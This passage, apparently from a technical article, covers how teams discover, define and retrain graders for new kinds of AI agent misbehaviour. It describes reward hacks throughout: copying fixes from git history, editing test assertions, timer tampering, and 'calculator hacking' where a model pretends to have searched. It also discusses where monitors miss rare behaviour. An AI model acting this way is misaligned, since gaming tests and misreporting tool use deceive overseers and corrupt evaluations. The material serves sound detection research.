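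Removing related categories together is also useful. In WildGuardMix, this would mean deleting one of the two disinformation topics, then both. If recall stayed high after the first deletion but fell sharply after the second, the earlier success came from training on the other topic. If recall stayed high after both deletions, the claim that the classifier has learned general signs of harm would be much more convincing.

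The number of categories limits what any of these tests can show. StepShield had six categories and LEG's test had four. If a saved grader recognises four out of five new behaviours, a 95% confidence interval for the share of new behaviours it would recognise runs from about 28% to 99%, even if we treat the five as a random sample. Collecting a hundred transcripts of each behaviour would make the recall estimates for those five precise but would hardly narrow that interval.

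## Finding and naming new behaviour categories

A held-out category test needs a behaviour that somebody has already described. To describe a new one, people have to come across it, notice that several cases belong together and write a definition that others can apply. Reading transcripts one by one is slow, because most of them contain ordinary work. A team that suspects its label set is out of date could instead proceed as follows:

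1. Gather transcripts with high rejection scores, transcripts that struck a user or engineer as odd, and a random sample.
2. Have a language model summarise each transcript, or each action in it, in a line or two.
3. Convert the summaries into embeddings and group similar ones into clusters.
4. Have a person or a model read several cases from each cluster and propose a name and a definition.
5. Apply the definition to fresh transcripts that played no part in the discovery, and check how many of the flags are correct.

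High rejection scores help with the first step only if they separate the new behaviour from familiar work, so the team also needs the other two sources. The summaries can also hide the behaviour. If the summarising model repeats an agent's false claim that it "fixed the timing function", the tampering will end up in a cluster with genuine repairs.

### Sorting known and new categories together

Image researchers have studied the clustering step on datasets where the true categories are known. In novel category discovery, a method receives labelled examples of some categories and assumes that every unlabelled input belongs to a new one. *Generalized Category Discovery* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) drops that assumption, so the method has to sort unlabelled inputs that can belong to either known or new categories. This is closer to a grader's situation, because a rejection score also marks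 some familiar behaviour as unknown.

Their method first trains a network to give similar images similar embeddings, then clusters the embeddings with a variant of k-means. Standard k-means starts with $k$ centres, then repeatedly assigns each input to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its inputs. In the variant, labelled examples stay in their own category's cluster, while unlabelled ones can join any cluster. With clusters for the labelled categories "edits tests", "hard-codes answers" and "harmless", plus one extra cluster, the timer transcripts could gather in the extra one.

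This requires a value for $k$, the number of categories, which is unknown. Vaze and colleagues run ordinary k-means on all the data with different values of $k$ and check how well the clusters match the known labels. They pair each category with at most one cluster and count labelled examples in leftover clusters as errors. They then choose the $k$ with the highest accuracy.

Suppose a team has 50 labelled cases of test editing and 50 of hard-coding, mixed with unlabelled cases of both and of timer tampering. With four clusters, the labelled hard-coding cases might split into groups of 30 and 20, which would lower accuracy on the labelled cases to 80%. With three clusters, accuracy could be 100%. With two clusters, timer tampering might be grouped with hard-coding, but accuracy would still be 100% because none of the timer tampering cases is labelled. The team therefore couldn't tell from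 accuracy on the labelled cases that three clusters are better than two.

This is less of a problem with many labelled categories, because too small a $k$ will probably merge two of them. Vaze and colleagues had labels for between half and four-fifths of the categories in each dataset. The accuracy figures below assume the correct number of categories.

| Dataset | Actual categories | Estimated categories | Accuracy on known categories | Accuracy on new categories |
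|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 10 | 9 | 97.9% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 100 | 100 | 76.2% | 66.5% |
| ImageNet-100 (objects) | 100 | 109 | 89.8% | 66.3% |
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 231 | 56.6% | 48.7% |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 230 | 57.6% | 29.9% |
| Herbarium19 (plants) | 683 | 520 | 51.0% | 27.0% |

The method did well on broad categories such as cats and lorries, and much worse on similar-looking birds, cars and plants. Forms of reward hacking are probably similar to one another too, since the same agent uses the same tools in all of them. The only large underestimate was for Herbarium19, where many species have few images.

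*Learning Semi-supervised Gaussian Mixture Models for Generalized Category Discovery* (2023) describes a method that estimates the number of categories during training. It splits and merges clusters depending on how compact and well separated they are. Better embeddings and better estimates of the number of categories improved each other.

### New topics that arrive in stages

A deployed grader encounters new behaviours gradually. *MOSLD-Bench* (Costache, Dragomir and colleagues, 2026) tests text classifiers in a similar setting, using about 960,000 samples in 12 languages, mostly news articles. A classifier starts with four labelled topics in each language. Three successive test sets then add new topics without labels, until there are 10 to 14 topics.

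Costache and colleagues compute an energy score for each text and treat the 15% with the highest energy as outliers. They cluster the outliers with k-means, trying between two and eight clusters, and choose the number with the best average silhouette. If a text's average distance is $a$ to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ to the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

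A text with $a = 2$ and $b = 5$ has a silhouette of 0.6, and a negative value means the text would fit better in another cluster. Each cluster then gets ten keywords that are common in it and rare in the others. The 40% of each cluster's texts that best match its keywords become training examples for a new category, and the classifier retrains before the next stage.

The table shows the accuracy of the simpler of their two versions. The averages give each language equal weight.

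| Topics | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, average of 12 languages | 90.6% | 88.3% | 87.2% |
| Discovered, average of 12 languages | 37.3% | 32.5% | 20.7% |
| Discovered, French | 85.9% | 47.6% | 29.3% |
| Discovered, English | 45.5% | 25.3% | 23.9% |
| Discovered, Romanian | 0.2% | 4.0% | 0.7% |

A classifier that never changed stayed about 95% accurate on the known topics but scored zero on all the new ones. Discovering new topics lowered accuracy on the known ones by a few points but usually raised overall accuracy, though the gain shrank as topics accumulated. In Turkish, the unchanged classifier had higher overall accuracy at all three stages.

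Fixing the outlier pile at 15% of the texts is one likely weakness. Three of the seven equally common English topics in stage 1 are new, so 43% of the texts are unfamiliar, and the pile can hold at most about a third of those. When a new behaviour is rare, the pile is too large. If 3% of 1,000 transcripts contain timer tampering, a pile of 150 contains at most 30 cases, and the other 120 or more transcripts will form clusters of their own.

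Costache and colleagues also gave GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, the stage 1 texts in French and Turkish and asked it to find and name the new topics. Its overall accuracy was lower than their own method's in both languages, at 71.3% against 88.9% in French and 45.4% against 50.7% in Turkish. For Turkish, it immediately proposed nearly the dataset's full list of original labels, which the researchers suspect it had memorised from its training data. A model that names clusters of agent behaviour could likewise list well-known reward hacks, whether or not the transcripts contain them. A team can guard against this by requiring the model to cite specific transcripts for each name.

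### Comparing groups of agents

Clusters of agent transcripts often reflect the task, such as work on a particular codebase, rather than the kind of behaviour. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that reduces this problem by comparing groups, such as several models on the same benchmark. The paper calls this unsupervised monitoring because the tool directs a person to unusual actions without deciding whether they are misbehaviour.

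Zhong and colleagues motivate their work with SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix known software bugs. Some agents ran the command `git log`, found the official fix in the project's history and copied it. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 an example, it called the command "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after they gave it the report that described the exploit.

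Hodoscope splits each transcript into single actions, and a language model summarises each action in two lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The summaries leave out project names, so that the same action in two codebases gets nearly the same summary. The tool embeds the summaries, places them on a two-dimensional map, and estimates how densely each group's actions cover each part of it. For group $g$ among $K$ groups, the difference at point $p$ is

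$$\Delta_g(p) = f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f_{g'}(p)$$

where $f_g(p)$ is the density of the group's actions there. If one model has a density of 0.6 at some point and two others have 0.1 and 0.2, the difference is 0.45. The map shows such areas in red, and a person clicks on points in them to read the underlying actions. The tool can also suggest a reading order that favours red areas but avoids actions close to ones already on the list.

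Commit0 is a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from a software library. The map for MiniMax-M2.5 on this benchmark had a distinctive cluster of git-history commands. The removed code was still in the history, and the agent had copied it. Nobody had reported this flaw before. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history and retested the models, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, which is consistent with the agent now having to write the code itself.

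Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. Every score is a multiple of one-sixteenth, so the benchmark probably had 16 tasks and these models lost two each. Those losses could partly be chance. The evidence for MiniMax-M2.5 is much stronger, because it lost five tasks and people had read the actions.

Hodoscope also recovered two known exploits. One was the git-history exploit on SWE-bench, where 79 of 4,006 actions by the model iQuest-Coder-V1 used `git log`. The other was on ImpossibleBench, whose tasks an agent can pass only by cheating. GPT-5's actions there formed separate clusters for changing test assertions, inserting special cases and keeping hidden state to fool the tests. Zhong and colleagues then measured how many actions, on average, a person would have to read before reaching the first clear case.

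| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without the group comparison | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN, a standard clustering method | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The group comparison made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. HDBSCAN did worse than Hodoscope on all three benchmarks, even though the researchers tuned it with the correct answers. HDBSCAN ranked actions by how poorly they fitted the other groups' clusters, so a single unusual action could rank as high as one that the target model repeated many times.

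These numbers make the search look easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers counted only within the group that contained the misbehaviour. A team that didn't know which model to suspect would have to work through several groups. The comparison also helps little if all the models cheat equally often in the same way, or if a team has only one group.

To test whether their discoveries improved a grader, Zhong and colleagues added six examples from the ImpossibleBench clusters to a prompt that already told the grader to look for cheating. The AUROC of GPT-4.1, an older model, rose from 0.679 to 0.712. But the AUROC of GPT-5.4-mini with high reasoning effort fell from 0.967 to 0.926, and its recall at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 86% to 58%. They suggest that the examples may have made the stronger model focus on specific hacks instead of reasoning more broadly. A team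 should therefore check that a new category's description does not make the grader worse at finding the old ones.

### How OpenAI found calculator hacking

Developers can also compare a new model with its predecessor before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this using real ChatGPT conversations with identifying information removed. The team cuts each conversation off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet in the taxonomy. The team adds any important new type, writes a grader prompt for it and keeps that prompt unchanged. After release, it runs the same graders on real traffic to check its predicted rates.

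The taxonomy's 20 categories for GPT-5.4 included a recent discovery, calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched. This behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new form of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic across the GPT-5 models they studied.

They report that the audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. This was a retrospective test on one fairly common behaviour, and they call it limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is. The graders later counted 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 from GPT-5.4, so the behaviour persisted after it was named.

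The audit of real GPT-5.4 traffic found no new type of behaviour. The team assumed that the audit always detects a type with at least ten cases in the sample. A type that occurs in 1 in 35,000 conversations should have 20 cases on average in a sample of about 700,000, and the probability of fewer than ten is about 0.5%. With up to ten such types, the probability that any of them has fewer than ten cases is at most 5%. This supports the claim that no new type was more common than about 1 in 35,000 conversations, but only if the assumption about the audit is correct.

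The simulation is also less likely to reveal a behaviour it reproduces poorly. It predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, about 21 times below the actual rate. At the predicted rate, 200,000 simulated conversations would contain three or four cases. If the behaviour had been new in GPT-5.4, an audit that needs ten cases could have missed it before release. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and say they have since changed the part of the pipeline they suspect.

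### Discoveries from outside the developer

Outsiders can discover some behaviour from the traces it leaves. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. As with Hodoscope, the behaviour stood out from normal activity, and no grader needed a category for it.

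OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised, within weeks, a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour found in training, evaluation and deployment (Fortune, 2026). Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover such events and that voluntary disclosure has limits. Disclosure matters for label sets because other developers can't add a category for a behaviour they have never heard of, even if their own agents do the same thing.

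### When to split or merge categories

A clustering algorithm can show that two groups of transcripts differ, but not whether they should be separate categories. Vaze and colleagues point out that people could label the same photographs of cars by manufacturer, model or variant, so in their view the level of detail comes from the labels rather than the images. *Learn to Categorize or Categorize to Learn?* (2023) calls the lack of a definition of "category" a major conundrum in this research, especially when new data require a different level of detail from the training data.

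For a grader, it seems sensible to give a cluster its own category if two conditions hold. First, people who have not seen the cluster can apply its written definition to new transcripts and mostly agree with each other. Second, the behaviour calls for a different response from neighbouring behaviours. Timer tampering meets the second condition, because locking the tests folder stops test editing but leaves the timer exposed. Separate clusters for test editing in Python and in Java would probably not meet it, even if they are well separated on a map.

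OpenAI's taxonomy provides an example of what merging categories can hide. Its "lying about tools" category covers misstated tool outputs and invented results. Calculator hacking is similar enough that a team could reasonably have put it there. The table gives GPT-5.4's rates per 100,000 replies, and the last row assumes that no reply falls into both categories.

| Category | Predicted | Measured | Size of error |
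|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 times |
| Both merged | 199.9 | 242.0 | 1.2 times |

If the categories had been merged, the study's worst prediction would have looked like one of its better ones, and nobody would have had a reason to investigate how the simulation handled the browser.

Splitting a category can also create a false trend. Suppose a team finds 40 cases of test editing per 1,000 transcripts in May. In June the agents behave the same way, but the team moves deleted tests into a new category, which takes 25 of the 40 cases. The reported rate for "edits tests" then falls to 15 per 1,000. The team can avoid this by keeping a parent category for the total and regrading the May transcripts with the June definitions.

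Overlaps between categories also affect the totals. If 40 agents edit tests and 20 hard-code answers, with 5 doing both, merging the two categories gives 55 agents, not 60. A grader that must choose a single label would hide this overlap, because it would count each of those 5 agents under only one behaviour. The number of categories also depends on how they are defined and merged, so eight kinds of reward hacking in one model and five in another can't be meaningfully compared unless the same definitions apply to both. The number of categories found also affects any estimate of how many remain unseen.

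### Behaviours that occur once or twice

Suppose one agent in 1,000 finds a way to read the hidden answers from a log file, and a team draws a random sample of 2,000 transcripts. The sample will contain two cases on average, and there is an 86% chance that it contains at least one. But two cases are unlikely to form their own cluster. K-means will usually assign them to the nearest large cluster, because moving a centre to fit two transcripts would make it fit hundreds of others worse.

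When a behaviour appears in only two of 2,000 transcripts, giving it its own cluster does little to raise the average silhouette score. Each transcript's score lies between −1 and 1, so changing two scores can move the average by at most 0.002, which small differences elsewhere in the data will easily outweigh. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in Hodoscope, where a behaviour from a single agent run may not form a visible cluster. A larger sample helps only if it contains enough additional cases. If the behaviour occurs in one in 1,000 transcripts, a team would need about 10,000 transcripts to expect ten cases.

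Someone who has read a single case carefully can still write a definition good enough to search for more. Docent, a tool released in 2025, turns a question in ordinary language into a precise description of a behaviour, then finds and counts matching transcripts. Inspect Scout, which the UK's AI Security Institute described in February 2026, scans transcripts for issues specified in advance. Zhong and colleagues note that both tools need someone to have a behaviour in mind, so they are good for finding more cases of log reading once one is known, but poor for finding the first. Finding the first case still depends on someone opening the right transcript, so it makes sense for people to read some of the transcripts that fit no cluster well and a few drawn at random.

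## Retraining on newly observed categories

A team can start updating its grader as soon as it has one well-documented case of timer tampering. Most of the work that follows concerns data rather than training:

1. Write a definition of timer tampering, including the borderline cases that do not count.
2. Collect more cases, along with harmless transcripts that look similar.
3. Search the old training and test data for timer tampering that nobody labelled, and correct those labels.
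4. Add a rule, change the grader's prompt or retrain its weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts).
5. Test the result on the new category and on every old one.
6. Release it under a new version number.

### From one case to a usable category

In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) describe building TRACE, one of the datasets in RH-Detect, around a list of 54 kinds of reward hacking. They subdivided an earlier taxonomy of a few broad kinds, such as specification gaming and reward tampering, using behaviours that other studies had reported. The list has four groups, depending on whether the agent exploits the tests, code quality, its own sources of information or the environment in which the program runs. These groups split into ten categories and then into the 54 subcategories, each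 with a one-line definition. For example, "assertion weakening" means replacing a meaningful check with a trivial one.

Even a list this detailed has gaps. Its closest entry to timer tampering is "timeout manipulation", which means extending a test's time limit so that a slow solution passes. An agent that alters the clock doesn't change the limit, so two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the entry covers it. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses only eleven categories, but one of them, "metric spoofing", explicitly covers timers, counters and scoring. The paper reports metric spoofing in 236 of 3,632 confirmed hacks.

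The definition also has to allow several labels per transcript. About 39% of the cases in TRACE contain more than one kind of hack, and the category counts in Terminal Wrench add up to about 1.8 labels per hack.

Harmless transcripts that resemble tampering matter because without them a grader could learn to treat any edit to the timing function as tampering. Deshpande and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to write the 517 TRACE transcripts, of which 249 are harmless. For each harmless one, they picked a behaviour from the taxonomy and asked for a conversation in which that hack is absent but takes some effort to rule out. For timer tampering, suitable transcripts would include one in which an agent repairs a faulty timer and one in which it switches to a more precise clock.

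Three software engineers then reviewed the transcripts and accepted about 81% of them. Their agreement on the kind of hack, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They rejected more transcripts in subjective categories such as complexity gaming, where the agent writes needlessly inefficient code. Such code is often hard to tell from ordinary bad programming, so a definition of this kind of category needs examples on both sides of the boundary.

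A new subcategory also helps little if the grader cannot apply it. Deshpande and colleagues asked six language models to describe the hacks in their own words, without the taxonomy, and compared the descriptions with the labels. The models scored roughly 0.6 to 0.95 out of 1 on mechanical exploits such as modified tests, but 0 to 0.4 on categories such as style manipulation and information leakage. These were the leading models in January 2026, so current ones may do better.

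Real cases of a new behaviour may be scarce, and prompting a model to cheat is one way to get more examples. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 transcripts of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solving programming problems. In one setting, the model could not edit the tests, but it was told to pass them by any means necessary and that hard-coded answers were acceptable. It took a shortcut in 22% of the transcripts on the test problems. Without that permission, it did so in 0.9%, or 37 of 4,000.

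Six graders trained on the prompted transcripts caught between 70% and 87% of those 37 shortcuts and flagged at most 0.4% of the honest transcripts. Prompted cases therefore seem usable as training data, at least when the tasks and the kinds of shortcut stay the same.

### Labelling attempts separately from successes

Suppose an agent tries to cheat by altering the timing function but edits the wrong copy of the file, so the reported time is still correct. If the label records only whether the exploit worked, this transcript counts as a negative example, and the grader learns to treat altering the timer as acceptable.

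Jiang and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving each transcript two labels. The "attempt" label is positive if the final files show a shortcut, such as weakened tests or hard-coded outputs. The "success" label is positive only if the program also passes the visible tests and fails a hidden set. They then trained the same kinds of grader on each label.

Some graders read Qwen3-8B's internal states, which are the numbers the model computes as it writes. Another put the finished files back into the model with a question about whether it had responded truthfully, and read the states at that point. Others used only the files. The table gives the AUROC for problems where the agent could edit the tests, calculated within each programming problem and then averaged.

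| Grader's evidence | Trained on attempts, tested on attempts | Trained on attempts, tested on successes | Trained on successes, tested on attempts | Trained on successes, tested on successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states, averaged | 0.962 | 0.752 | 0.303 | 0.987 |
| Internal states, eight highest-scoring tokens | 0.981 | 0.721 | 0.650 | 0.968 |
| Internal states after an honesty question | 0.990 | 0.815 | 0.149 | 0.882 |
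| 22 fixed features of the files | 0.991 | 0.782 | 0.246 | 0.833 |
| Word frequencies in the files | 0.946 | 0.676 | 0.331 | 0.789 |

Four of the five graders trained on successes did worse than chance at finding attempts. This is because only 294 of the 11,003 attempts with editable tests in the training data succeeded, so the success label marked the other 10,709 as negative examples.

Another possible explanation was that the graders trained on successes had seen few successful test edits, because nearly all the successes in the training data came from the setting where the agent could not edit the tests. Jiang and colleagues checked this by retraining two graders only on transcripts with editable tests, using 294 positive examples for each label. The graders scored 0.94 and 0.99 at finding attempts when trained on attempts, but 0.44 and 0.18 when trained on successes, so the label itself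 was responsible for much of the difference.

The effect is smaller when most attempts succeed. When the agent could not edit the tests, 79% of the attempts on the test problems succeeded, and some graders scored about 0.99 at finding attempts with either label.

The two middle columns of the table also show that neither label can replace the other. A grader trained on attempts is mediocre at identifying the exploits that worked, which someone correcting a benchmark score needs to know. It makes sense to record both whether each transcript contains an attempt and whether it worked, and decide later which label to train on. Bercovich and colleagues similarly keep 1,441 runs that earned no reward separate from the confirmed hacks and the legitimate solutions. They had told the agents to look for exploits, so many of these runs may contain failed attempts, and using them all as examples of honest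 failure would repeat the mistake above.

### Relabelling the old transcripts

The old training data were labelled before anyone had heard of timer tampering, so any cases in them are probably labelled "harmless". Suppose 90 of the 9,000 old transcripts with that label actually show timer tampering. The team collects 60 new cases, labels them correctly and retrains without checking the old data.

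The grader now has 150 examples of timer tampering, of which 60 have the right label and 90 have the label "harmless". If nothing else distinguishes the two groups, training pushes the grader towards a single probability $p$ of tampering for all of them, by minimising the average penalty

$$L(p) = -\frac{60 \log p + 90 \log(1-p)}{150}$$

Of the 150 training examples of timer tampering, 60 are labelled correctly and 90 older ones are still labelled "harmless". The training loss on these examples is smallest when the grader gives the correct label a probability of $p = 60/150 = 0.4$. The grader then gives "harmless" a probability of 0.6, so it clears timer tampering despite the 60 correct examples. If the team finds and relabels 70 of the 90 old cases, $p$ rises to $130/150$, or about 0.87.

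The contradiction can also cause a mistake that is harder to notice. If the 60 new cases come from a newer model with a distinctive style, the grader can fit every label by treating timer tampering as a violation only when it appears in that style. It would then do well on a test set of similar new cases but miss timer tampering by other models.

The test data need relabelling too. If 10 of 1,000 test transcripts labelled harmless contain timer tampering, a grader that correctly flags those 10 will appear to raise 10 false alarms. The team might reject the better grader for that reason.

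Reading all 9,000 transcripts again would be slow. The team can instead prompt a language model with the new definition, tell it to flag even doubtful cases, and have people check the flagged transcripts. People should also read a random sample of the rest, because the model may miss exactly the cases the team needs.

Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge transcripts, but at first sent it only those in which the agent had passed or changed the visible tests and submitted a program of at least 20 characters. Many agents had emptied the test file and submitted no program, so the length filter removed them. The researchers noticed that they had missed these cases when they judged a random sample of 1,000 unjudged transcripts and found 104 shortcuts. Wider judging then added 8,413 positive cases. In the training data, 6,409 of 26,329 attempts (24%) had previously been labelled negative.

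The graders had learned from those labelling errors. On the transcripts with emptied tests, two graders trained on the old labels had AUROCs of 0.16 and 0.20, so they usually ranked these attempts below honest failures. Another scored 0.80, so wrong labels don't harm every design equally. After retraining on the corrected labels, every grader in the main comparison scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on all the added cases combined.

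Translating labels from one taxonomy to another is much quicker but does not solve this problem, because it can't recover behaviours that the original labellers overlooked. Quan and colleagues built RH-Detect partly by mapping the labels of older datasets onto their own categories, for example by looking for style-related keywords in School of Reward Hacks.

### A rule, a prompt or new weights

The team now has a definition and clean data and must decide which part of the grader to change. The times below are rough guesses because they depend on the team and its review process.

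| Change | Time needed | Examples needed | Effect on old categories | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a rule | Hours | One case to write it, plus look-alikes to test it | None, if the rule only adds a separate flag | Delete the rule |
| Change the prompt | Hours to a day | A definition and perhaps a few examples | Can change any judgement | Restore the old prompt |
| Retrain the weights | Days to weeks | Often hundreds or more | Can change any judgement, including by forgetting | Restore the saved weights |

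A rule could flag every transcript in which the agent changes the timing function. This would immediately catch the known form of tampering, but it would also flag every honest repair to the function and miss an agent that tampers with the clock another way. Such a rule works best as a temporary measure that sends transcripts to a person for review.

A prompted grader can apply a whole definition instead of a single pattern. *SafeVision* (2025) describes an image grader that was given eight new categories, including gambling and cults, as written policies with four text examples and no change to its weights. The grader performed about as well as general-purpose models and much better than two other specialised graders. *LiSA* (2026) is designed for settings with even fewer examples, where the only evidence is occasional user reports. It leaves the underlying grader fixed and organises the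 reports into reusable guidance.

The model processes the whole prompt for every judgement, so a change made for a new category can also affect judgements about old ones. Adding new examples made one of Zhong and colleagues' graders worse. A changed prompt therefore needs the same tests on old categories as a retrained classifier.

Retraining suits a stable category with plenty of examples, though a small classifier that reads a larger model's internal states may need fewer than expected. With 294 positive examples, one of Jiang and colleagues' graders scored 0.990 at finding attempts, compared with 0.992 with all 11,003. Another scored 0.941 with 294 and 0.983 with all 11,003, so the number needed depends on the grader's design.

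These options also work in sequence. A team could add a rule on the day it confirms the first case, replace the rule with a definition in the prompt that week, and retrain once it has collected and relabelled enough transcripts.

### Why a classifier forgets

Class-incremental learning means adding categories to a trained classifier in stages while keeping its accuracy on the old ones. The main difficulty is forgetting, where training on a new category makes the classifier less accurate on earlier categories.

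Suppose the team adds a fourth output for timer tampering to a softmax classifier and trains it only on the new cases. Each example changes logit $z_i$ in proportion to $t_i - p_i$, where $p_i$ is the current probability of category $i$, and $t_i$ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the rest. If the classifier gives a transcript of timer tampering probabilities of 0.70 for hard-coding, 0.15 for editing tests, 0.10 for "harmless" and 0.05 for timer tampering, the logits change in proportion to −0.70, −0.15, −0.10 and +0.95.

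Each timer-tampering transcript lowers the three old logits, and no example raises them. The categories share most of the network, so the hard-coding logit also falls for transcripts that do show hard-coding. After enough training, the classifier may label almost everything as timer tampering.

The most direct remedy for forgetting is replay, in which the team mixes old labelled examples into the new training data so that hard-coding transcripts keep raising the hard-coding logit. If the team still has all its old data, it can retrain on everything. Costache and colleagues note that forgetting is easy to address when access to the old data is unrestricted. But privacy rules may require a team to delete user conversations, and retraining a large model on a growing dataset is expensive.

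Distillation needs fewer old examples. Before the update, the team runs the old classifier on the training transcripts and saves its outputs, then trains the new classifier to reproduce those outputs for the old categories while learning the new label. If the old classifier gave a hard-coding transcript 0.85 for hard-coding and 0.10 for editing tests, the new one is trained to give similar scores, because the scores preserve more detail than the label alone.

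*iCaRL* (2016) combines replay and distillation in a method designed for images. It stores a limited number of examples, called exemplars, from each category. To add timer tampering, it would work as follows:

1. Run the old network on the new timer transcripts and the stored exemplars, and save its outputs for the old categories.
2. Add an output for timer tampering. Train the network on both sets of transcripts, using the true labels as targets for the new output and the saved values as targets for the old ones.
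3. Discard some exemplars from each old category to make room. If there is space for 2,000 exemplars, going from four categories to five reduces each category's share from 500 to 400.
4. Choose exemplars for timer tampering one at a time, so that their average embedding stays as close as possible to the average of all the timer transcripts.
5. Give each new input the label of the nearest prototype, using the average embedding of a category's exemplars as its prototype.

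The last step avoids a weakness of the usual output layer, whose weights for an old category may no longer suit the embeddings after the network changes. The method instead recalculates the averages from the exemplars with the updated network. According to *Revisiting Distillation and Incremental Classifier Learning* (2018), iCaRL's developers attribute its performance to the choice of exemplars, the nearest-average rule and the distillation.

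Distillation can pass an old classifier's mistakes on to a new grader of AI behaviour. If the old classifier gave timer transcripts 0.95 for "harmless", the new one will learn to do the same from the saved outputs. This is the same as the relabelling problem, except that the wrong labels come from the old classifier. A team could avoid most of it by distilling only on old transcripts that it has already checked for the new behaviour.

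### Safety graders that have gained categories

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a safety grader in commercial use through seven versions (v0 to v6). Each update responds to a new kind of threat in the service's traffic. The grader is retrained on all the data kept so far and goes live only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on that threat. For one new category, misinformation about territorial sovereignty, the score rose from 21.56 at v0 to 98.98 at v2. The study reports that general performance stayed intact as categories were added, as one would expect when the old data remain in the training set.

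The same study tested an earlier grader, AdaptiveGuard, which updates itself when a detector marks an input as unlike its training data. AdaptiveGuard scored only 18.80 on the sovereignty category and 70.05 on another new category. The detector didn't mark the inputs as unlike the training data, so no update started.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) had reported far better results. Its developers updated a single copy of the system on ten kinds of attack in sequence, after which it blocked 100% of the attacks of every kind. They concluded that it retained what it had learned about the earlier kinds. The two studies' results are compatible because all ten kinds were methods of attack, and in the rival study AdaptiveGuard also came close to the newer grader on attacks but struggled with new categories of ordinary-looking content. The effectiveness of automatic updating is therefore limited by the quality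 of the rejection score that triggers it.

Other systems limit forgetting by leaving existing components unchanged. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes RouteGuard, which trains a separate expert model for each new threat, freezes the existing experts and updates only the router that decides which expert receives an input. Freezing prevents forgetting in the existing experts but not in the router. If the router starts sending hard-coding transcripts to the timer expert, the effect on the results may be the same as if the hard-coding expert had forgotten its category.

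Bhavaraju and colleagues group rejected inputs into new classes and retrain the classifier without a person checking the labels. They report accuracy gains of 27 to 69 percentage points across images, text and sensor data. Gains this large are plausible because the starting classifiers presumably made most of their errors on classes they had no label for. Skipping the human check seems riskier for a grader of agent behaviour, since the behaviour in a new group might turn out to be harmless.

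### Testing the old categories and the new one

Jiang and colleagues also measured the effect of adding a second kind of cheating to a grader's training data. They trained some graders only on transcripts where nearly all the cheating involved editing tests. Then they added transcripts in which the agent could not edit the tests and cheated by hard-coding answers or writing special cases for the visible inputs.

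| Way of combining the internal states | Test editing: before | Test editing: after | Hard-coding and special cases: before | Hard-coding and special cases: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weighting of tokens | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.671 | 0.997 |
| Eight highest-scoring tokens | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.959 | 0.997 |
| Last token only | 0.962 | 0.958 | 0.592 | 0.995 |

The added transcripts improved every grader on the second kind of cheating and lowered AUROC on the first, test editing, by at most 0.016. Overall AUROC would not have shown this loss, since for the grader with learned weighting it rose from 0.878 to 0.982 while AUROC on test editing fell. A team should therefore compare old and new versions category by category.

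A change that seems unrelated to the new category can also make a classifier worse on cases found earlier. One of the graders adds up the scores of many small classifiers, and the researchers chose how many to use by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the training data and tests on the rest. After the relabelling, the results for 44 and 88 classifiers differed by less than 0.0001, and the procedure picked 88. On the test-editing problems, counting only the cases found before the relabelling, the version with 88 scored 0.948, while 44 would have scored 0.978. Detecting this difference requires a separate test on the old cases.

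The tests should also include the harmless look-alikes. No task should appear in both the training and the test data, because the grader could otherwise recognise the task instead of the behaviour. Jiang and colleagues divided their data by programming problem for this reason.

If the update passes, the team releases it as, say, version 8 and saves the definition, the list of training transcripts, the threshold and the results for each category. It should also keep version 7 working so that it can reverse the update if something goes wrong and regrade old transcripts when it needs comparable rates.

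These comparisons need more care with fine categories than with broad ones. A human reviewer who checked 305 of Jiang and colleagues' labels agreed on whether there was a shortcut in 97.0% of cases, but on the exact category in only 78.5%. Most disagreements were between hard-coding and special cases, or between test tampering and other ways of bypassing the evaluation. A small shift between two such categories after an update may therefore reflect how the labellers separated them.

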